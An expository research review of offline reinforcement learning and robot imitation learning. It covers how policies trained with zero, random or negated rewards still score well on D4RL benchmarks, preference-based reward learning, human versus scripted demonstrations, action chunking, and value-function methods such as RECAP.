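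Some researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning now avoid these robot datasets. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on MetaWorld instead because policies can earn high returns on D4RL even with incorrect rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets on which random or constant rewards fail.

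## Offline reward learning with the reward set to zero

On many D4RL datasets, offline reinforcement learning produces good policies even when every reward in the data is zero. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this while looking for datasets on which to test a method that learns rewards from preferences. They replaced every reward in each dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies on the result. If such a policy does as well as one trained on the true reward, a high score on that dataset is no evidence that a method has learned a good reward.

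### How much the true reward adds

Shin and colleagues tried four offline algorithms. Their main table uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the smoothly weighted form of behavior cloning (BC). Each score is the average of three training runs. They measured what an uninformative reward costs as a degradation percentage:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(T - B,\; 0)}{T - W} \times 100\%$$

T is the return of the policy trained on the true reward. B and W are the best and worst returns among three alternatives: training on the constant reward, training on zeros, and acting at random. In Maze2D-umaze, where a ball has to reach a fixed target in a small maze, this gives

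$$\frac{104.4 - 56.5}{104.4 - 49.5} = 87\%$$

Most of the policy's advantage over random actions therefore depended on the reward. On HalfCheetah medium, the same calculation gives (4,096 − 3,984) / (4,096 + 286), or 2.5%.

| Dataset | Random actions | Zero | Constant | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
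| HalfCheetah medium | −286 | 3,898 | 3,984 | 4,096 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah expert | −286 | 493 | 511 | 468 | 0% |
| Hopper medium | 18 | 964 | 1,193 | 1,152 | 0% |
| Hopper random | 18 | 29 | 130 | 123 | 0% |

With a threshold of 20%, they kept five of 17 datasets for testing reward learning: the two mazes, a simulation of merging traffic, HalfCheetah random and the complete kitchen set.

HalfCheetah random and the kitchen are doubtful choices. HalfCheetah random is at the threshold, and the true reward raised its return only from −48 to 11, while policies trained on medium data return about 4,000. The kitchen's 25% degradation is hard to reconcile with its scores, which are 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward. On the mixed kitchen set, training with the constant reward gave a higher score than training with the true one, so the degradation should be zero, but the table lists 16.7%.

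The mazes are much clearer cases. In their recordings, a ball travels between random locations, so the actions alone don't indicate the target.

### Why zero rewards turn AWR into cloning

AWR weights each recorded step by exp(A/λ), where λ is a constant and A is the advantage, R − V. R is the return that followed the action in the recording, and V is the estimated average return from that state. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero, every weight is 1, and the loss is the ordinary BC loss. The zero-reward column of the AWR table therefore reports BC results. On HalfCheetah medium, BC comes within 5% of a method that has the true reward.

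A constant nonzero reward can still favor some actions over others, because episodes can end early. Suppose that after a certain posture, half the recordings last another 100 steps and half last another 20. With a reward of 1 per step, R is 100 or 20 and V is 60. At λ = 20, the two weights are e² and e⁻², so 98% of the weight goes to the actions that kept the robot up. A constant reward of −1 would give 98% to the actions that led to an early fall. This effect is the offline counterpart of the termination bias in adversarial imitation.

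The Hopper results fit this account. On the random data, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one, while the zero reward lost most of the return. The degradation is still 0% because the formula uses the better of the constant and zero results. On HalfCheetah medium, where every episode has the same length, those two results differ by only about 2%.

### Expert data and failed runs

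Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data make a reward unnecessary. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so a policy trained only on expert recordings should act like the expert whatever the reward.

The AWR results support this only weakly. On HalfCheetah expert, AWR returned 468 even with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on the medium data. It also did worse on Hopper expert than on Hopper medium. The reward made little difference in these rows, but AWR didn't reach expert performance. AWR with zero rewards is BC, which can come close to the expert on HalfCheetah expert data, so the problem was probably AWR's training.

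Some results for the other algorithms are more convincing. BEAR, which also restricts the policy to actions like those in the data, returned 11,329 on HalfCheetah expert with the true reward, 11,269 with a constant and 10,628 with zeros. BCQ, a similar method, returned about 11,000 with all three rewards on HalfCheetah medium-expert. But on the expert data, BCQ returned only 64, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) returned 258 with the true reward and 3,547 with zeros. With only three runs each and failures this large, many of the rows can't be used to support or reject the claim.

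How much the reward matters also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, AWR's return fell by less than 5% without the true reward. CQL's return fell from 5,603 with the true reward to 1,145 with a constant reward and −512 with zero reward. CQL's return with the true reward was higher than AWR's best return of 4,138, so it could also fall further.

### Random and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that reexamined ValueDICE, independently found the same effect and studied it on a larger scale in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents across five algorithms, 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

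The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, one of two algorithms in the study already proven by their designers to guard against actions missing from the data.

| Dataset | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2D medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
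| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The negated reward penalizes Hopper for staying upright and moving forward. ATAC still scored 91.5 with it on the medium data, far above BC and slightly above its own score with the true reward. Offline RL's resemblance to BC may explain the HalfCheetah expert result, but it cannot explain why a policy trained with the wrong reward beats BC by almost 40 points. The BC policy stayed up for about 540 steps on average, while the zero-reward policy stayed up for nearly all 1,000.

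### Pessimism and long recordings

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with a bias in the data. Pessimism means that an offline algorithm assigns low value to whatever the data don't cover, so the policy avoids it. Even an action that appears in the data gets a low value if it tends to lead to situations that don't. The resulting policies tend to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this effect of the penalty in the training objective a "survival instinct."

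One illustration is a grid world in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings in which the agent touches lava stop at that point. All others run to the end of the episode, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there. A simple pessimistic algorithm solved the task with each of the three wrong rewards, learning the same policy every time, while a policy trained by behavior cloning failed.

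A numerical example shows how that can happen. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and seven out of ten recordings turn left at a fork and hit lava at step 3. The other three turn right, reach the key and stay until step 10. A clone that takes the most common action turns left. A pessimistic learner counts every step missing from a recording as −2, which is worse than any actual reward. With zero rewards, the left turn has a value of 7 × (−2) = −14 because seven steps are missing, and the right turn has a value of 0. With negated rewards, the lava gives +1 and the key gives −1, so the values are −13 and −1. The learner turns right in both cases.

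The example works because longer recordings are also better, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. Hopper and Walker2D have this bias because their episodes end when the robot falls. In the Hopper medium dataset, an episode's return is almost proportional to its length.

Li and colleagues call the general condition positive data bias. Data are 1/ε-positively biased for a wrong reward if every policy that does best on that reward, among those that stay within the data, comes within ε of the highest possible true return. They prove that, under this condition, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data comes close to the best true return, provided the data include everything the best policy would do. Data from a single optimal policy meet the condition perfectly, since the only way to stay within them is to act as that policy did. This proves the argument about expert data,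 which the AWR scores could not do.

They also propose an estimate that anyone with access to the simulator can compute:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{zero}, J_{random}, J_{negated}),\; 0\}}$$

J* is the best achievable return, and each of the other terms is the true return of a policy trained on one of the wrong rewards. If J* is set to the expert's score of 100, ATAC's results give 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. A value of 1 means the worst of the wrong-reward policies had a true return of zero. On the Hopper and Walker2D expert sets, all three policies scored above 100, so the estimate is infinite.

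The estimate measures the algorithm as well as the data. With CQL in place of ATAC, Hopper medium drops from 12 to 1.6.

### Removing the falls

For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2D, but not the normal ones, Li and colleagues also deleted the terminal transitions, the steps on which the robot falls. Otherwise the algorithm would treat having fallen as a permanent, fully recorded state, and falling would count as a way of staying within the data. The deletion is reasonable, but it builds the knowledge that falling is bad into the training data.

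To separate the two changes, they also trained on the true reward with the falls deleted:

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
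| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

ATAC's score on Hopper random is four times as high with zero rewards, but most of that gain also appears with the true reward once the falls are removed. CQL collapses on Walker2D medium equally with zero rewards and the true reward, so the collapse does not show that it depends strongly on the reward. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable without terminal signals. Only the Hopper medium-replay row shows a large loss that is clearly due to zeroing the reward.

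The true reward also influenced the choice of settings. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that affect an algorithm's pessimism, kept the one with the best benchmark score, and then trained ten new agents with it. The results therefore show how well policies trained with a wrong reward can perform when someone can check them against the true reward.

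### Where wrong rewards fail

Wrong rewards reduce performance most when the data contain several ways of surviving. The medium-replay sets, for example, come from many policies, some of which stay upright without getting far. On Hopper medium-replay, training on a wrong reward lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points, though the score stayed well above BC's.

HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so its data have no length bias, and algorithms trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than BC. In the medium-expert set, complete episodes score anywhere from about 0 to nearly 100, and staying within the data doesn't favor the better ones. With wrong rewards, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 to between 41 and 46, worse than BC and about the same as the medium policy.

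Li and colleagues infer that more varied data can worsen results when the reward is poor, contrary to the usual advice to collect data as broadly as possible. They also warn that if the recordings favor behavior the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may fail to overcome that bias.

Pessimism does not explain all the results. The Decision Transformer has no pessimistic component, and with zero rewards its target return contains no information. It still scored 60.7 on Hopper medium-replay, where BC scored 26.7, and 81.1 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where BC scored 67.9. One possible reason is that its input includes up to 20 earlier steps. If a run has started well, this history could help the network continue in the style of the better recordings. The study did not test this.

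The Meta-World results depend on how the recordings end. For each of the 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded ten runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs with random noise added to its actions. They changed the environment so that a successful run ended with a terminal signal, while a failed one timed out after 500 steps. The algorithm can then treat success as a state that lasts forever, but it has no data on what follows a timeout. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for BC. On a bin-picking task, BC succeeded 72% of the time, compared with only 41% for ATAC with the true reward.

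In the original Meta-World, successful and failed runs both last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally have no positive bias. Researchers who have moved from D4RL to Meta-World to make sure that the reward affects their results therefore benefit only if their recorded runs continue after success.

Li and colleagues also used the effect deliberately. In a safety benchmark with 16 tasks, they deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary offline RL on the rest. ATAC's policies stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized safe-RL algorithm for each task. As with filtered BC, selecting the data served a purpose that one might expect to require a reward.

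### Behavior missing from the recordings

Shin and colleagues had looked for suitable datasets to test Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). OPRL trains seven reward models on comparisons between recorded clips, then requests a comparison of the two clips on which the models disagree most. After several rounds, it uses the learned reward to label every step in the dataset, and AWR trains a policy on those labels. In the benchmark tests, a synthetic rater made the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher true return.

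Their results are easier to interpret alongside the scores for uninformative rewards. The next table normalizes scores so that random actions score 0 and AWR with the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Constant reward | Reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11 | −16 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 95 | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper medium | 83 | 104 | 94 |

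A constant reward beat the learned reward on Hopper medium and trailed it by only six points on HalfCheetah medium, although the learned reward looks excellent in every row. In the mazes, nearly the whole score came from the learned reward, which took no more than 15 comparisons to learn.

Shin and colleagues then designed tasks in which the desired behavior was absent from the data. One dataset shows a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze, and none of its clips contains a full circuit. One of the paper's authors compared clips, preferring counterclockwise movement, and the resulting policy circled the maze continuously. Other sets of preferences produced paths shaped like a Z or a digital 2. In a maze with a forbidden region, 25 comparisons were enough to teach a detour around it.

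They made a second test from CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to control a hinged pole. The data were 1,000 episodes of random actions, all 200 steps long so that early endings could not reveal the goal. The team trained three policies on these data, one to balance the pole and two to spin it like a windmill in opposite directions. The table shows the number of steps, out of 200, on which the desired behavior occurred.

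| Behavior | Recorded data | Policy trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

The windmills are particularly good evidence that the learned reward mattered, because the same recordings produced windmills in both directions and only the preferences differed. A bias in the data could have favored only one direction. With the reward set to zero, AWR would have cloned random actions.

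In a pilot study, six people each compared 100 random pairs of clips to teach a goal location in the medium maze, and OPRL learned from 15 of the answers. With everyone's answers pooled, the policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for a reward of zero. The method for choosing informative questions didn't help here, since 15 random questions gave 122.5. All six participants also successfully taught the counterclockwise orbit. The study shows that people can communicate a simple goal through comparisons, but the researchers assigned both goals, so it did not test goals that people find hard to state or disagree about.

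### Controls in recent preference studies

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) includes a zero-reward control. The paper proposes a way to track a reward model's uncertainty with less computation, in order to ask better questions. To test the learned rewards, Zhou and Biyik used them to train policies with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a common offline RL algorithm, and compared these with IQL policies trained on the true reward and on a reward of zero. On most tasks, the policies trained on learned rewards scored between the other two. If the true-reward and zero-reward scores are close together on a task, differences between learned rewards on that task mean little.

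*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) compares its policies with IQL trained on the true reward, which shows how much room for improvement remains but not how much the learned reward contributed. It also measures the correlation between the learned and true rewards at each step. This is useful because a constant reward cannot correlate with the true reward, even if the policy trained on it performs well.

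Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, show that a poor reward can hurt performance in a different setup. They first trained a general-purpose policy without rewards, then used a reward to select what it should do. On two simulated walker tasks, running and flipping, the rewards learned from preferences clustered in the middle of their range. Policies selected with these rewards earned much lower returns than policies selected with the true reward.

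When a method starts from a cloned policy, a BC baseline can partly serve as a zero-reward control. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) clone a policy from expert demonstrations, then improve it by asking for preferences between new runs. In four environments, the combination lost less return during learning than either BC or preference learning alone. Their theory also implies that preferences add less as demonstrations accumulate, because for a fixed number of preference rounds, the bound on the method's total lost return goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

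A pessimistic offline RL algorithm can beat BC without any reward, though, so BC is not a sufficient control for offline RL. The next table lists Li and colleagues' results alongside scores for two preference-based methods, P-IQL and Preference Transformer, trained on human comparisons. Those scores come from the study that introduced Contrastive Preference Learning.

| Dataset | BC | ATAC, zero reward | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
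|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D medium-expert | 103.0 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 19.3 | 67.2 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 106.4 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Average | 50.7 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 88.1 |

Both preference-based methods beat BC by about 30 points or more on average, but ATAC did about as well with zero rewards, so the gain may not come from the human judgments. The comparison is rough because ATAC is a different algorithm and benefited from having falls deleted from its data and settings chosen by benchmark score. IQL averaged only 48 with zero rewards, but that figure is no better as a control, because IQL did badly on most of these datasets even with the true reward once the falls were removed. Measuring what the human comparisons added would require running IQL with zero rewards on the unmodified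 data.

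## Robot manipulation from human demonstrations

Most recordings in the D4RL comparisons came from policies trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The ranking of methods can reverse when people provide the recordings. On simulated robot arms, one offline RL method beat behavior cloning (BC) on recordings of trained policies but lost to it, often badly, on recordings of people.

### Six operators and a trained policy

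The evidence comes from five simulated tasks in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). In *Lift*, a robot arm picks up a cube; in *Can*, it moves a drink can from one bin to another; and in *Square*, it fits a square nut over a rod. In *Transport*, one arm hands a hammer to another, and in *Tool Hang*, one arm assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it.

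The recordings had three sources:

- **Trained policies.** RL trained a policy on Lift and Can, and the team recorded 300 attempts by each of several copies saved along the way. Most copies never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70 to 80% of the time.
- **Skilled operators.** An experienced person steered the arm with a smartphone, usually for 200 demonstrations per task.
- **Mixed operators.** Six people of varying skill gave 300 demonstrations per task.

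There are no trained-policy recordings for the other three tasks, because RL could not solve them even after much tuning.

The offline RL methods received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates in percent when the methods read object positions directly from the simulator. BC-RNN is BC with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

| Task and source | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL |
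|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, trained policies | 65 | 71 | 91 | 64 |
| Can, trained policies | 65 | 69 | 75 | 1 |
| Can, skilled | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| Can, mixed | 86 | 100 | 63 | 22 |
| Square, skilled | 79 | 84 | 50 | 5 |
| Square, mixed | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Transport, skilled | 17 | 71 | 7 | 0 |
| Transport, mixed | 11 | 65 | 3 | 0 |
| Tool Hang, skilled | 29 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

On the Can task, BCQ scored 11 points higher than BC with recordings from the trained policies, but 23 points lower with recordings from the mixed operators. CQL's scores are weaker evidence of a difference between human and machine recordings, since CQL also failed on the trained policies' Can recordings.

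Recordings of the trained policies include many failed attempts, which a success reward can distinguish from successful ones. Human demonstrations show the task being completed, so the reward distinguishes them only by how soon they succeed.

Mandlekar and colleagues made another dataset without this difference. For each of 100 starting positions in Can, an operator recorded one success and one failure in which the arm threw the can out of reach. Value learning should do well on this dataset, because the two recordings start alike and end with different rewards. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time and CQL 6%, compared with 64% for BC and 70% for BC-RNN. IRIS, which combines memory with value learning, did best at 75%.

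Filtered BC would probably have beaten all of them, though the study did not include it. BC-RNN was nearly perfect when trained on 100 good Can demonstrations, which is about what a success filter would have left.

The scoring rule can explain how plain BC did better than 50% even though half of its recordings throw the can away. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result. A policy that always had a 50% chance of success would get a best score of about 65% by luck. The rule applies to every method, so it inflates the scores more than it changes the ranking. It does matter for real robots, where nobody can test 40 versions of each policy. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, or the last version, gave success rates 10 to 100% lower in relative terms.

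### Better and worse operators

The six operators were two experienced people, two adequate ones and two beginners. The beginners took longer, averaging 357 steps on Square compared with 185 for the experienced pair. Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations and on combinations of two pairs.

| Operators | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
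| Beginners | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| Adequate | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| Experienced | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| Experienced and beginners | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| Experienced and adequate | 91 | 100 | 57 | 74 |

With the same number of demonstrations, the operators' skill changed BC's success rate by 26 points on Can and 37 on Square. These differences are larger than the gaps between many of the methods researchers compare, so readers need to know who gave the demonstrations to interpret a BC score.

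Whether to discard the beginners' recordings depends on the network. Adding them to the two experienced operators' recordings lowered BC's score on Square from 59 to 47 but raised BC-RNN's from 66 to 73. This may be because the preceding steps show which operator's style a recording follows, so a network with memory can separate the styles, while one without memory blends them.

BC-RNN also worked from camera images. On Tool Hang it succeeded much more often with images (67%) than with exact object positions (19%). On a real arm, with 200 demonstrations per task and no further tuning, it succeeded in 97% of attempts at Lift, 73% at Can and 3% at Tool Hang.

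### What human recordings are like

People's recordings are hard to study because they are expensive and nobody can change one property at a time. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, therefore wrote scripts that move a simulated arm in a more human way. They suggest that human demonstrations have three properties that earlier artificial data lack:

- The movements stay close to a few smooth paths, whereas older scripts vary their movements mostly by adding random noise.
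- The next action depends on more than the current state. An operator who has decided to grasp a block from the left keeps to that plan, although the block's position does not reveal it.
- People use different grasps, speeds and strategies for the same task.

Human actions are also distributed differently. Trained policies and older scripts often push each control to its limit or use its whole range almost evenly, but people do neither.

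Park and Levine's benchmark, OCBench, has 28 tasks, such as stacking blocks and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its scripts generate demonstrations by drawing random waypoints for each phase of a task, connecting them with smooth curves, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering from it. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on a constant supply of new demonstrations, and a shortage of data cannot explain its failures.

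### Overfitting and larger datasets

Park and Levine trained policies on 30,000 demonstrations of moving two blocks and on 10,000 of a task with blocks, a drawer and a window. In both cases, the loss on held-out data reached a minimum and then kept rising, while the success rate generally did not fall. Success was substantially lower at the minimum loss than at the end of training, so following the usual advice in supervised learning to stop when held-out loss begins to rise would have produced worse policies.

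They also compared datasets that differed only in size, drawing four independent datasets for each size. On a one-block task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000. On the drawer-and-window task, policies trained on 30,000 did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000. Both differences were statistically significant. Researchers had seen the same reversal in driving and robotics and suspected that the larger datasets contained different kinds of behavior. That cannot explain the result here, because the datasets differed only in size. The effect persisted with networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters.

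Park and Levine have no full explanation, but they suggest that an overfitted policy closely follows the most similar recorded movement, which keeps it near familiar states and limits compounding error. In *Demystifying diffusion policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for policies that generate actions by removing noise. They suggest that such a policy finds the training image closest to the current camera image and retrieves the action paired with it, and that this memorization helps.

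The result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that BC got worse with long training on a single demonstration. A policy that has memorized 10,000 demonstrations can usually follow one that resembles its current situation, but a single memorized demonstration may not be similar enough.

### Acting in chunks

Many current robot policies predict a chunk of future actions and carry out all of them before observing the state again. Park and Levine compared policies that choose one action at a time with policies that choose 25, which is half a second of movement at 50 actions per second. On a one-block task and a one-disk version of the Hanoi puzzle, the chunked policies worked, while the one-action policies almost always failed, even with unlimited new data.

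A chunked policy may do better because it makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. To test this, Park and Levine trained a policy that still chose every action separately but saw a state from up to nine steps earlier. It made as many decisions as an ordinary one-action policy but still did well, though not as well as a chunked policy. They also removed the hidden plans from the data by changing the script to pick a new plan at every step. This narrowed the gap between one-action and chunked policies but didn't close it. Both compounding error and hidden plans therefore seem to matter.

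*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) rejects three common explanations based on experiments in simulation and on real robots: that chunks keep behavior consistent over time, that they reduce the number of decisions in a task, and that they help the network learn better internal features.

Showing a policy its recent past should help if hidden plans are part of the problem, but the results are mixed. BC-RNN's memory helped on nearly all of Mandlekar and colleagues' human datasets. In OCBench, history could hurt performance. Policies that saw the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrations more accurately but succeeded less often. They may have learned to repeat the last action, like the cloned driver that keeps braking because it was already braking. Neither study explains why the results differ.

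Prediction error on recorded states was also a poor guide to success in another experiment. Park and Levine rescaled the inputs in four ways that preserved all the information. The four resulting policies had almost the same losses but very different success rates. The policies' error on states they reached themselves, measured against a fresh plan from the script, was a better guide to success.

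### Benchmarks with trained experts

These effects are weak or absent in data from trained policies. Park and Levine found a much smaller gap between one-action and chunked policies on the trained-policy recordings from Mandlekar and colleagues' study, where small networks also did as well as large ones. Networks used on D4RL typically have about half a million parameters, whereas success in OCBench kept rising with network size up to about 500 million. OCBench's demonstrations are scripted rather than recorded from people, and most of its results average only two training runs, but earlier work with human data had found the same main effects.

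A BC baseline that is adequate on a benchmark like Walker2D can be far too weak for human demonstrations. If a researcher reuses the same small network, predicts one action at a time and stops training at the lowest held-out loss, a reward-learning method may score higher only because the BC baseline was weak. Ho and Ermon used held-out data to decide when to stop training BC, a rule that would have lowered BC's score in OCBench.

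Offline RL's successes do not carry over reliably either, as BCQ's results show. A benchmark that needs an expert trained with RL can include only tasks that RL can solve. RL failed on Square, Transport and Tool Hang even with a reward the researchers wrote. A method that inferred the demonstrator's reward perfectly and then ran the same RL algorithm from scratch would also fail, while BC-RNN reached 84% on Square.

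### Preferences about separate qualities

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tests whether human judgments add anything to a policy that already clones successful recordings. Its method, FPL, asks people to compare two recordings on several named qualities instead of choosing the better one overall. It has four steps:

1. A person watches two recordings side by side and judges which is better on each quality, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. In some tasks the person also chooses the qualities.
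2. A reward model learns to score a recording on any named quality, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The policy clones all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores written into its instructions.
4. At test time, the instructions ask for high scores.

The last two steps resemble Decision Transformer, with several learned scores in place of one known return.

The real-robot tests used one arm and four tasks. In the bowl task, the robot had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user chose. The filtered BC baseline trained on the original demonstrations and the policies' own successful attempts, without any preferences. Two more baselines used FPL's training method with a single judgment of overall quality. One used as many pairs of recordings as FPL, and the other used roughly as many separate judgments (800 to 1,625 per task). The table gives percentage success rates over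 20 attempts per method on each task.

| Task | Pairs compared for FPL | BC | Filtered BC | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 68 | 65 | 64 | 77 | 94 |
| Plate toast | 295 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Cube into chosen bowl | 250 | 33 | 29 | 43 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | | 31 | 37 | 33 | 34 | 75 |

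The extra successful recordings raised the average by six points, but with so few attempts, that gain could be due to chance. Overall preferences did no better than filtered BC, even with at least 800 judgments per task. Judgments on separate qualities beat filtered BC's average by 38 points.

The bowl task exaggerates FPL's lead because BC and filtered BC had no way to learn which bowl the user wanted. A random choice is right a third of the time. Without that task, FPL still averages 73%, versus 40% for filtered BC.

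The same task, though, gives the best evidence that the learned scores had an effect. Changing only the requested scores made the robot move the cube to a different bowl, usually the right one, which a policy that ignored the scores could not do.

Overall preferences probably failed because the judgments were hard to make. If the robot uses the spatula but drops the toast in one recording, and picks the toast up unhygienically with its gripper in another, two people could reasonably disagree about which is better. Success labels were also incomplete, and policies trained on them put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. On the toast task, people used 41 different labels to describe what they cared about. Collecting each judgment was also about 1.85 times faster when people answered several questions about each pair of recordings.

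In a simulated task where the arm had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them, FPL succeeded 84% of the time using 70 pairs. Training on overall preferences instead gave 73 to 79%, so separating the qualities added little. Filtered BC succeeded 9% of the time because the data contained few complete successes. Another baseline averaged the scores from FPL's reward model and used them to weight the cloning loss. It reached 18%, so the learned reward helped little unless the policy could take the scores as instructions.

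A second simulated task required the arm to place a nut on the right-hand peg. The demonstrations included fast movements to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. FPL always succeeded and took 253 steps on average, while filtered BC succeeded 92% of the time and averaged 406 steps. Filtering had no fast placements on the right to select. FPL could combine speed with the correct peg because it had learned about each separately.

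### Success labels and value functions

Filtered BC treats every successful attempt alike. A value function can also be used to identify which parts of an attempt went well. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence used one to train a large robot policy in *π∗0.6* (2025). The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their training method, RECAP, calculates reward with a fixed formula instead of inferring it from people's choices. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the formula subtracts 1 for every step and a large amount for failing. RECAP learns a value function that predicts the remaining reward, so for successful attempts it estimates how many steps are left.

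Suppose the value function predicts 50 more steps, and after the next action it predicts 45. The advantage of that action is

$$A = r + V_{next} - V_{now} = -1 - 45 + 50 = 4$$

so the action saved about four steps. (RECAP can also add up the reward over several steps before it makes the second prediction.) The method marks each action as having a positive or negative advantage, depending on a threshold, and the policy clones all the data with this mark as an extra input. At test time, the user asks for positive actions.

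Amin and colleagues trained the policy to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. But the RECAP policies also had new recordings of the robot's own attempts and human corrections, so the gains cannot be attributed to the value function alone.

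A narrower test on T-shirts and shorts used two rounds of 300 attempts by the robot, without corrections. Completions per hour rose by about 50%. On the same data, advantage-weighted regression (AWR) had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. Amin and colleagues describe AWR as a kind of filtered imitation, because it gives little weight to much of the data. But AWR sets those weights using the learned value function, so the comparison is more about how to use a value function than whether to use one. They did not test a policy that simply cloned the successful attempts.

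*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) compares plain behavior cloning (BC) with filtered BC and RECAP-style training on a robot that moves chess pieces. The study started with a policy that had learned from 10,000 demonstrations and succeeded 60% of the time, and recorded 10,000 of the policy's attempts. Filtered BC trained on the demonstrations and the successful attempts, while the RECAP-style versions trained on everything, with labels from a value function. None of them beat plain BC by more than the evaluation noise. Filtered BC was about three points ahead of plain BC at two intermediate amounts of training, but not at the largest.

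Part of the difficulty was that a large value function, trained for several passes over the data, memorized how each recorded attempt ended. With 50 steps left it predicted exactly 50, and one step later it predicted 49, so the advantage was −1 − 49 + 50 = 0 whatever the robot did. The researchers switched to a smaller value function and a single pass over the data, but the resulting policies still only matched BC.

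A value function may improve speed more than success rate, since a success filter keeps slow attempts as well as fast ones. The FPL study's right-peg task is loosely consistent with this. A RECAP-style policy succeeded 89% of the time and needed 356 steps, while filtered BC succeeded 92% of the time and needed 406. Each method had three training runs, so even the difference in steps is uncertain.

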